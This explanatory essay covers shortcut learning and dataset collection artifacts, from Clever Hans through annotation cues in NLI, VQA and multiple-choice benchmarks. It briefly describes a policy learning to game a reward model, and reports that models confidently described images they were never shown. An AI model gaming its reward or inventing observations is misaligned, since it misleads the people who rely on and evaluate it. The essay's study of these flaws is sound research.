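# When an AI's answers are right for reasons tied to how its training data was collected

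## What it means to be right because of how the data was collected

A machine-learning model learns from examples that people have collected, such as photographs, sentences, or scans from a particular hospital. The way these examples are collected leaves patterns in the data. When those patterns happen to match the right answers, a model can answer correctly by relying on them, and it will keep doing so as long as new inputs come from the same source. Researchers have several overlapping names for this, including shortcut learning, spurious correlation and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, uses "Clever Hans effect" to mean strong performance that relies on unintended or irrelevant features that happen to correlate with a dataset's labels.

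### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse belonging to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, who had taught him with wooden pins, a counting frame and spoken number words. Hans answered by tapping a hoof, and he seemed able to add, read, spell, work out the weekday of a date and pick the wrong note out of a chord. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men looked for deliberate tricks and found none. Much of the public concluded that the horse could think, although the commission had not tried to answer that question. Hans also answered strangers correctly while von Osten was away, so a private code between horse and master seemed unlikely.

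The psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran the decisive experiments that October and November. He describes them in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), the English edition of a book first published in German in 1907. He changed the usual procedure so that in some tests the questioner did not know the answer. When Hans had to tap out the number on a card, he was right in 98% of 42 tests if the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 tests if nobody present did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, then 29 of 31 when they repeated the same sums with the totals known. Tests with large blinders showed that sight was involved, since Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and in only 2 of 35 tests when he certainly could not.

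After asking a question, people leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up very slightly without noticing, and Hans took this as the signal to stop. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for three plus four and stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped fourteen times.

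Pfungst also offered a reconstruction, which he called hypothetical, of how Hans learned to do this. The pins, balls and words changed from lesson to lesson, but the teacher's body always moved at the right count. Hans got bread or carrot whenever he stopped there. Von Osten believed that he was rewarding arithmetic, and every reward did go to a correct answer. Hans was often off by one and had trouble with large numbers, as a pupil might, but these mistakes happened because the questioner's attention wandered.

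### Two routes to the same label

Suppose a fruit grower wants a camera that can sort ripe pears from unripe ones. Her team photographs 1,000 unripe pears on a cloudy Monday and 1,000 ripe pears on a sunny Thursday. They test each pear by hand, so every label is correct.

A model can now get from a photograph to its label in two ways. It can use the look of the skin, which changes as a pear ripens. This is the *intended feature*, the information that the designers meant the model to use. It can also use traces of the collection protocol, which is the full procedure that produced the dataset, including who took part, what they saw, what instructions they had and how they selected the items. The team photographed the ripe pears on Thursday, which was sunny, so those photographs have hard shadows. The link between hard shadows and the label "ripe" is a *collection artifact*, a regularity that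 links inputs to labels because of how the data was gathered rather than because of the task.

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) defines a similar idea formally. Let f(x) be 1 if an input x has some feature, such as hard shadows, and 0 if it does not. Let D be the distribution that the training data came from, and D* the ideal distribution we would like a model to learn for the task. Then f is a dataset artifact if it correlates with the label in D but not in D*. This definition describes only the data, so finding out whether a particular model uses the artifact takes a separate test.

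Ordinary training gives a model no reason to prefer the skin. A classifier is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in a photograph and puts out a probability, for instance 0.7 for "ripe". A loss function then turns the distance between that output and the label into a number. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, which comes to about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.11 for 0.9. The training program nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, moves on to more photographs, and repeats this many times over. The loss depends only on the output and the label. A confident "ripe" that comes from shadows lowers it exactly as much as one that comes from skin. (Why training so often settles on the artifact when either would do is a question with its own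 formal literature, which a later section takes up.)

### Why the usual test misses it

The standard safeguard is a held-out test set. The team sets aside some of its photographs at random, trains the model on the rest, and measures its accuracy on the ones set aside. This catches overfitting, where a model has in effect memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. It does not show whether the model relies on the shadows, because the held-out photographs were also taken on Monday and Thursday.

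| Photograph | Number collected | Answer from skin | Answer from shadows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe pear, sun | 1,000 | ripe | ripe |
| Unripe pear, cloud | 1,000 | unripe | unripe |
| Ripe pear, cloud | 0 | ripe | unripe |
| Unripe pear, sun | 0 | unripe | ripe |

Accuracy on the test set estimates how often a rule's answer matches the label for photographs drawn from the collected distribution. The two rules disagree only in the bottom two rows, and that distribution contains no such photographs, so both rules get the same score. Collecting another 20,000 photographs on the same timetable would only measure that score more precisely. Photographing a hundred pears on a cloudy Friday, half of them ripe, would distinguish the rules, since the shadow rule would call every pear unripe and get 50 right.

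Real datasets usually contain some exceptions, but a few do not help much. Suppose that 50 pears of each kind had been photographed on the wrong day. The shadow rule now scores 95%, and so does a skin rule that misjudges one pear in twenty. A held-out set of 400 would contain only about 20 photographs of these exceptions, too few for average accuracy to show which rule a model uses. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, met this problem when they compared methods for correcting image classifiers. Validation and test sets often share the training data's spurious correlations, so accuracy stays high and overstates how well a model will generalise. The exceptions were also so scarce that validation data became unreliable for choosing between models.

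*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when location no longer predicted the category. At least three rules fitted the original pictures (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test on similar pictures could have shown which one the network had learned. Nothing in the training data marked shape as the right rule, though people find it the obvious one.

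Hans passed many held-out tests of this kind. He got new sums right because the questioner still knew each answer and leaned forward to watch. *Model Science* (2025) accordingly ranks evaluation on data from a separate source, such as a different device, a level above evaluation on fresh data that resembles the training set. A separate source helps only if it lacks the particular link in question. If a second orchard also photographed its ripe pears on sunny days, the shadow rule would score well there too.

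### Label errors, leakage and honest clues

Several other faults in data look similar to artifacts but need different repairs. Random label error is the easiest to tell apart. If a tired worker mislabels one pear in twenty at random, no feature of the photographs predicts which ones, so a model learns nothing general from the mistakes and their effect tends to average out as the dataset grows. An artifact persists in a larger dataset collected the same way, and it can occur even when every label is correct. Labeling errors can also create an artifact if they follow a pattern, as when a worker calls doubtful pears ripe whenever the sun is out.

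Data leakage means that training uses information that will be missing when the model is in use, or that the test set is not really separate from the training set. If the team took three photographs of each pear and split them at random, the model could recognise individual pears in the test set. Splitting by pear would fix that, but the model could still use shadows to predict ripeness. Relying on shadows is a separate fault, because they will still be visible when the grower installs her camera but will no longer indicate ripeness. The two faults can overlap, for example if the date is part of a file name that the model receives as input.

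Collection artifacts can be hard to distinguish from evidence that is real but incomplete. Pears ripen as the season goes on, so a late date is evidence of ripeness in any orchard, whatever schedule the photographers followed. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates "sampling-induced" correlations, which are created by how the data was collected, from "world-induced" ones, which exist anyway. For example, it classes the correlation between waterbirds and water backgrounds as world-induced, because waterbirds do appear more often against water. Whether a classifier should use the water depends on whether its task is to judge the bird by its own features or by its habitat. The collection artifact defined above is the sampling-induced kind, although a world-induced correlation can be just as unwelcome in a given task.

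It can help to test whether changing a clue would change the right answer. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the review "the pizza was amazing", in a dataset where both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive opinions because the reviewers like pizza. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the opinion positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. By the same reasoning, putting a pear in the shade does not make it unripe. But a clue can fail this test and still be useful. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of night-time light and the tides, which have a stable link because both follow the moon, even though neither causes the other.

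Some researchers want a rule that needs no such judgement. *Competency Problems* (2021) proposes that in language understanding no single feature, such as one word, should carry any information about the label by itself, so every such correlation counts as spurious. This rule has some appeal for designing a hard test, and the next section shows how much single words can reveal about the label. Eisenstein objects that the condition almost never holds. In his toy grammar it requires perfect balance both between topics and opinions and in the use of negation, and it treats "amazing" as just as suspect as "pizza". He concludes that nobody can define spuriousness usefully without knowledge of the domain, and the pear example supports him. The grower should let her model use the date if she wants to know which crates to ship this week, but not if she is testing whether a camera can read the skin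 of a pear. Likewise, a model that answers questions about a passage from general knowledge, without seeing the passage, has a good reason for its answers, but the test no longer measures reading.

### When the label is somebody's judgement

So far, each label has recorded a fact that someone could check, as by pressing the pear. Much of language model training relies on a different kind of label. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a model that can already follow instructions and adjusts it using records of what people prefer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes RLHF as now one part of a longer sequence of training stages, and the part most concerned with style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

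The process begins with *preference data*. People called raters read two or more responses to the same prompt and choose the one they like better. Developers then train a *reward model* on these choices. It gives each response y to a prompt x a single score, r(x, y), and the standard formula, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) states it, turns two scores into a predicted choice:

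P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training raises the probability of the choices that raters made. The last part is the *policy*, which is the language model itself. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

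The reward model is thus a classifier like the one for pears, with a pair of responses as its input and the rater's choice as its label. It can be right in the same two ways, since a response may have won because it was better or because of something in how the developers gathered the comparisons. Testing the model on held-out comparisons from the same raters under the same instructions will not show which.

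When labels record people's preferences, an artifact of data collection can affect the label itself. Suppose the grower stops asking which pears are ripe and asks visitors which of two photographs shows the nicer pear. Sunlit pears win more often. The sunlight may well have influenced the visitors even though it didn't make the pears ripe, and the grower can't check their choices by pressing the pears. Lambert notes that the way an interface displays options influences what people prefer, and that the chosen response is often not correct, only better than the alternative on the screen. In mathematics, a program can check the answer and build the comparison from that, but for tone, tact or helpfulness, people's choices are usually the only evidence available.

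It is also harder to agree on what counts as an artifact. A rater who picks the longer of two answers may value thoroughness, or may be short of time and treating length as a sign of effort, and the recorded choice is the same either way. Unlike the pear classifier, the policy also produces new material to get a high score. A program that composed pear photographs to score well with this reward model would learn to add sunshine, regardless of how it depicted the pears.

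Pfungst could prove that Hans was not adding, because three plus four is seven no matter who asks. Preference data has no comparable set of correct answers, so someone has to decide which of a rater's reasons should count before any experiment can show which of those reasons the model has learned.

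## How annotators' writing habits give away the label

The people who write examples for text datasets often give the label away, as the weather did in the pear example, even when they label everything correctly. Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a system receives two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*. It has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or might be true or false given the premise (neutral). Some researchers took success at this task as a sign that a system understood language.

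### Three sentences for every caption

The early hand-labelled NLI datasets had at most a few thousand training examples, which is very few for a neural network. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, described a way to collect far more. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, read photo captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The caption became the premise and the three new sentences became hypotheses, each labelled according to which kind of sentence the worker had been asked to write. The resulting dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), has 570,152 sentence pairs.

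The team also had four more workers judge each of about 57,000 pairs to check the labels. At least three of the five people involved agreed on 98% of these pairs, so the labels were largely sound.

Each of the three kinds of sentence has an easy way to write it. One worker had the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". For the true sentence, the worker wrote that there were at least three people on a loading dock, since a vaguer version of a true statement is still true. For the neutral sentence, the worker added a motive, that the woman was selling the sticks to help provide for her family. For the false sentence, the worker used "not", writing that the woman was not taking money for any of her sticks. All three labels are correct, but someone could make a good guess at each without reading the caption.

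### A classifier without the premise

The bamboo example comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, by Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018). To measure how well such guessing could work, they trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier, on SNLI's hypotheses and labels without the premises. FastText treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. This was a partial-input test, in which a model gets too little of the input to be able to work out the answer properly. The classifier labelled 67.0% of the test hypotheses correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%.

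They repeated the test on MultiNLI, a later dataset built the same way from more varied premises, including fiction, letters and telephone conversations. The classifier scored 53.9% on test examples from the same genres as its training data and 52.3% on examples from other genres, against majority baselines of about 35%. The cues were weaker than in SNLI but worked almost as well on new genres as on familiar ones, which suggests that they came mostly from the writing task.

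The words that give away each label match the three kinds of sentence annotators were asked to write. Entailed hypotheses in SNLI often use general terms such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" where the caption mentions a dog, a guitar or a beach. Neutral ones add modifiers ("tall", "sad", "favorite") or reasons that begin with "because". Contradictions use "nobody", "no" and "never", or say that somebody is sleeping, which rules out almost any activity in a caption. "Cat" also points to contradiction, probably because many of the captioned photographs show dogs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that every SNLI hypothesis containing "nobody is" has the label contradiction. The same negations top the list of cues in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*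 (2026), which tests a way of training models to rely less on them.

The length of a hypothesis is also a clue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Some workers seem to have written entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of these hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Even the words most strongly associated with a label are fairly rare, so the classifier's 67% accuracy must come from many small habits combined.

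A model that also receives the premise need not rely on these writing habits. To test whether models did, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test set into examples that fastText had labelled correctly ("easy") and the rest ("hard"). Three of the strongest NLI models of the time scored between 84.7% and 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set. They got 92% to 93% of the easy examples right but only 69% to 73% of the hard ones. The hard examples may be harder for other reasons as well. The models' accuracy on them was still about twice the majority baseline, so the models had evidently learned something about inference, though their scores on the whole test set overstated how much.

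### Sentences that nobody wrote to order

For both SNLI and MultiNLI, workers knew the label before writing the hypothesis. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets, including eight whose hypotheses came from other methods, using a neural network instead of fastText.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Commonest label | Hypothesis alone |
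|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them for a given label | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI (same genres, development set) | Workers wrote them for a given label | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers turned into statements | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| JOCI | Programs generated likely facts | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| ADD-1 | Premise with an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
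| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| SPR | Templates filled from an older dataset | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| FN+ | Premise with a word replaced | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| DPR | Premise with a pronoun replaced | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The network beat the baseline by the most on the two datasets that workers wrote on request. On four others, it did no better than always guessing the most common label. Those four are also the smallest of the ten, with roughly 3,000 to 10,000 examples each, so the network may have had too little data to find their cues.

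The hypotheses in FN+ can give away the label even though no one wrote them by hand. The dataset's builders made many of the non-entailed hypotheses by swapping a word in the premise for an unsuitable one, which produced sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues read 200 of the hypotheses. Of those that the network correctly called entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those that it correctly called not entailed, so the network could do fairly well by detecting ungrammatical sentences.

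The large gain on SPR comes from general knowledge. Many of the dataset's hypotheses state that something in the premise was sentient, or was aware of an event. A model can accept "Experts were sentient" and reject "The campaign was sentient" without reading the premise. As with reading questions answered without the passage, the knowledge is sound, but the test no longer measures inference. Poliak and colleagues found no general rule linking how a dataset was built to how much its hypotheses reveal about the label.

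### Who wrote the sentence

Besides the habits that many workers share, individual workers have their own, and a small number of people often write most of a dataset. In OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, one worker wrote 24% of the examples. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied OpenBookQA, MultiNLI and CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. They further trained BERT, a language model, on each dataset.

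Adding the annotator's ID number to every example raised the model's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI, even though an ID number carries no information about how to answer a science question. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, was small enough to be chance. When trained to name the author from the text alone, the model recognised the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect, but its scores stayed below 0.5 on MultiNLI.

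A random split puts each annotator's examples in both the training and test sets, so a model can score higher by learning the annotators' writing habits. Geva and colleagues removed that advantage by testing models on examples from annotators who had written none of the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than with random splits of the same size for all five groups of new annotators they tried. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for some groups and rose for others, with drops of up to about 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MultiNLI.

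A drop could also mean that the new annotators wrote harder questions. To separate the two explanations, the team took the five most productive annotators of each dataset in turn, held out all of that person's examples, and then moved 10% to 30% of them into the training set. If the questions were just hard, a few extra examples should not help much. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, so the model had done worse because it hadn't seen those writers' habits. Accuracy barely changed on MultiNLI, which suggests that the held-out examples were harder. MultiNLI is also much larger, with about 400,000 examples from 380 people, who shared the work more evenly.

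Recent work shows how much text it takes to recognise an annotator. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, used an NLI dataset in which the same four people labelled every pair and explained each choice in their own words. One wrote longer explanations than the others, and another used more words like "might" and chose "neutral" most often. The team converted each label and its explanation into a vector *e*, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and converted the sentence pair into a vector *q*. Both had length 1. Most of what an explanation contains is about the particular pair, so they subtracted the part of *e* that points in the same direction as *q*:

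e′ = e − (e · q)q

A classifier given one such vector, rescaled to length 1, identified the right person 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Averaging the vectors of 50 annotations by the same person raised this to 96.4%, because the writer's habits recur while the subject matter varies from pair to pair and tends to cancel out. The vectors include the chosen label, so part of this success may come from how often each person picks "neutral" rather than from style. The test also involved only four people, so the figures don't establish how accurate the classifier would be with a pool of hundreds. But a prolific annotator may contribute thousands of examples to a training set, far more than the 50 that were enough here.

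Language models can learn to reproduce these habits. Chen and colleagues trained a separate copy of a small model on each annotator's past work, and each copy's labels matched its annotator's 64% of the time on average, compared with 47% for the same model without that training. These habits are a collection artifact only if they also correlate with particular labels or answers.

### Examples in the instructions

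Some habits start with the people who design the task. SNLI's instructions included a worked example for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field". The example for entailment, a sentence that must be true, was "There are animals outdoors". The example for neutral, a sentence that might be true, was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". "Animal" and "outdoors" later turned out to be among the strongest signs of entailment, and added purposes like "to catch a stick" turned out to be a sign of neutrality. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers, although workers might have found the same tricks without it.

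Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for this effect in 14 datasets, most of them for question answering. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed one wording pattern, and about 61% of the items that workers then wrote followed the same pattern. For a set of questions about how long events last, all three examples in the instructions began with "how long", as did 88% of the questions workers wrote, although they could have asked for "the duration of" an event instead.

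A small experiment supports the view that the examples in the instructions caused these patterns. Ten graduate students wrote questions for two of the tasks, with and without the original examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions when the instructions had examples and in 38% when they did not. For the second task, the share of questions asking for a name fell from 32% with examples to 8% without them.

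A model trained on questions that follow a few common patterns can do much worse on questions that don't. In DROP, a dataset of questions that require arithmetic on a passage, 62.5% of the questions follow patterns such as "How many yards" or "How many touchdowns". A model trained only on those questions scored 75.7 out of 100 on test questions of the same form and 31.8 on the rest. The rest were not harder in themselves, since after training on all the questions the model scored 76.0 on the patterned questions and 78.9 on the others.

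When workers copy a question opening such as "how many", they mostly make the dataset narrower than the task, because the opening does not reveal the answer. SNLI's instructions had a more direct effect. They gave a separate example for each label, so a worker who copied the style of the entailment example left a clue to that label.

Replacing the workers with language models makes the problem worse. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's instructions, almost unchanged, to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. BERT, trained on the hypotheses alone, scored between 86% and 96% on the three machine-written datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. A simpler classifier passed 60% on each of the three using only ten words. Each dataset in effect had a single annotator. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, and Mistral began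 thousands of its true sentences with "There", as the worked example does. The machine-written hypotheses shared few words with SNLI's for the same premise, so the models had not just copied the old dataset. Yet a classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, better than on SNLI itself, so people and language models evidently took similar shortcuts when given the same task.

Newer datasets do not always show the problem. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports F1 scores of only 21% to 29% for two language models given only the hypothesis. But those models had not been trained on the dataset's hypotheses, as fastText had on SNLI's, so they had less opportunity to learn its writers' habits.

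### Whether current language models still use the cues

A modern language model can attempt NLI without training on SNLI or MultiNLI, so it might depend less on their quirks. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with RoBERTa, an older model trained specifically for NLI, on samples of a little under 300 easy and 300 hard SNLI examples. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 98.9% on the easy examples to 83.1% on the hard ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 96.3% to 85.6%. The team also replaced every premise with "Something is happening", which gives almost no information about whether a hypothesis is true. RoBERTa still gave the original label for 51.4% of the easy hypotheses, but for only 28.1% of the hard ones. They did not run GPT-4o on this version, so its smaller drop in accuracy is only indirect evidence that it depends less on the quirks.

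The broadest recent test is by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who deleted all the nouns from NLI examples and gave what was left to eight large language models. People find many such examples difficult or impossible to label. The measure was the share of above-chance accuracy that survived:

R = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

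With three labels, chance accuracy is 33.3%, so a model that fell from 90% to 73% would have kept 70% of its advantage over chance. Seven of the models kept between 36% and 70% of their advantage on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI, whose annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled a strong model. The exception was Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, which kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on Adversarial NLI.

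MultiNLI has been on the internet for years, so the models might have memorised it. To rule this out, the researchers built new examples with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, some in MultiNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid the known cues. Volunteers checked the labels. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MultiNLI-style examples (50% to 75%) than on those written to avoid the cues (37% to 57%).

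Deleting nouns leaves "not", "no" and "never" in place. When the researchers instead kept only the nouns and verbs, which removes those words, the order reversed in all seven models tested this way. The models kept 42% to 59% on MultiNLI-style examples and 62% to 74% on cue-free ones. Memorisation cannot explain the reversal, because the new examples could not have been in any model's training data. The two sets do differ in other ways, such as the longer hypotheses in the cue-free set, and most examples were checked by only one volunteer.

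The same models were right on 93% to 98% of complete examples without cues, so they can draw these inferences without relying on the cues. The deletion tests show that they can also use the cues when little else is left. It is harder to measure how much the cues contribute when the whole pair is present, because the cue and the inference usually lead to the same label on an ordinary MultiNLI example.

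## How question phrasing and answer options give away the answer

The wording of a question about a picture often reveals what the picture shows. Researchers first measured this in visual question answering, where a model gives a short answer to a question about a photograph. For VQA, the best-known early dataset, people wrote about 614,000 questions for 204,000 photographs while looking at them.

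### Questions written in front of the picture

People looking at a street scene usually ask about a clock tower only if there is one. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reported that answering "yes" to every VQA question beginning "Do you see a..." gave 87% accuracy, without looking at the photograph or reading the rest of the question. For questions beginning "Is there a clock", the answer was "yes" 98% of the time. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". The tennis figure probably reflects which photographs were collected more than how people phrase questions.

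Even if the whole dataset had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, the opening words of a question would still predict its answer. To prevent this, the same question needs different answers for different photographs. Goyal and colleagues showed workers each question with the 24 photographs most similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photograph. In the resulting dataset, VQA v2, most questions come with two similar photographs that have different answers. A model given only the question must answer the same way for both, so it gets at least one wrong.

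The pairing was incomplete. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, sometimes because exceptions are rare, as with "What color is the banana?" For about 9% of questions, the most common new answer was the same as the old one. A model trained on questions alone scored 48.2% on the original dataset and 43.0% on VQA v2. The system that had won the 2016 VQA competition scored 60.4% and 59.1%, respectively, so its lead over the question-only model grew from 12 points to 16.

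### What the options reveal

The answer options in a multiple-choice test can also give away the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. If a benchmark had no training set, they trained the model on half of the test items and tested it on the other half. A later section covers this kind of stress test.

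| Benchmark | What it contains | Random guessing | Options alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | Questions with one true and one false answer | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | Questions from human examinations | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU with extra machine-written wrong options | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate questions written with a model's help | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 10% | 51% |

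MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder than MMLU. GPT-4 Turbo wrote additional wrong options, raising the total from four to ten, which should have made guessing less successful, but the options-only model did slightly better. One likely reason is that the correct option and most of the wrong ones now had different authors, so a difference in style could separate them. Options can also give away the answer when one author writes them all. When a language model wrote both the questions and all the options for a replica of MMLU, options-only accuracy was 61%. The workers who wrote SNLI's sentences likewise wrote true statements differently from false ones.

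Some attempts to fix benchmarks have missed cues of this kind. The original TruthfulQA had several options per question, and its maintainers cut them to two after other researchers showed that picking the odd one out often worked. GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag, is harder to guess from the options for a model that hasn't been trained to do so. But a model that Chandak and colleagues trained to guess this way scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

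Length is one of the simplest cues. The correct option may be longer because the question writer added qualifications to make it indisputable, which wrong options don't need. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a set of medical questions with images, looked for items whose correct option was longer than all the others. It asked GPT-5.4 to lengthen one or two wrong options in each item, unless that would change the medical meaning.

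Some models favour longer answer options. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads both images and text, on 200 questions about bird photographs in which the correct option was the shorter one. Decoding the model's internal state after each processing layer showed no consistent preference in the early layers. From layer 14 onwards, the model on average favoured the longer, wrong option, and it typically settled on its final answer by layer 24. The paper concludes that length acts as a learned sign of confidence, which often outweighs the picture when the options are hard to tell apart.

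### Working out the missing question

A model that answers without seeing the question may still be reasoning well. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question with the options "soda can", "styrofoam plates", "motor oil" and "medicine". A model could use a shallow trick and pick the soda can because soda is the only drink. It could also infer that the question is about recycling and pick the soda can because it knows which items are recyclable.

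In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four language models on three benchmarks, showing them only the answer options. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 33 points. They could sometimes reconstruct the question from the options, but not often enough to explain all of their success.

Models' written reasoning gives more evidence of how they answer without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), all twelve models tested scored well above chance when given only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers read 180 reasoning traces from three of the models. Some traces relied on how specific an option looked, as when a model chose "1.5" because it was the "messiest" number. Others recalled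 facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the question. The guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time on ARC when the model answered correctly, but only 9% of the time when it answered wrongly.

A written trace may not show how the model reached its answer, but these traces passed three checks, including whether they mentioned clues the researchers had planted in the options. An edit to one question also supports the reading of the shallow cases. For a question about demonstrating an exothermic reaction, Gemini 2.5 Pro had picked "car engine" because the other three options were kitchen items. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", the model no longer got the question right from the options alone.

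BenchMarker, a tool for checking multiple-choice tests, counts an item as having a shortcut only if at least two of three models solve it from the options alone and the question they infer differs from the real one. The second condition seems reasonable for a science test, since inferring the question also takes scientific knowledge. It matters less for questions about a particular image, because guessing the question correctly does not reveal what is in the image.

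Models also might not use the options this way when they can read the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built 820 commonsense questions to test for this reliance and found none in twelve models. The evidence for images is less reassuring.

### Answers about images that were never there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call an answer a "mirage" when it describes a missing image as though the model had seen it. They first sent models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. The models, which included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Adding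 an ordinary instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate for most models to between 90% and 100%.

The team then removed the images from six benchmarks and ran four models on them: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two generations of Gemini Pro (2.5 and 3). Three benchmarks are medical or biological: VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The others, MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME, cover academic subjects and general video. The prompts did not mention that anything was missing. For each pairing, the researchers calculated a "mirage score":

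mirage score = 100 × (accuracy without images / accuracy with images)

Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were at the upper end. MMMU-Pro's designers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, but GPT-5.1 still answered 829 of the benchmark's 1,730 questions correctly without images.

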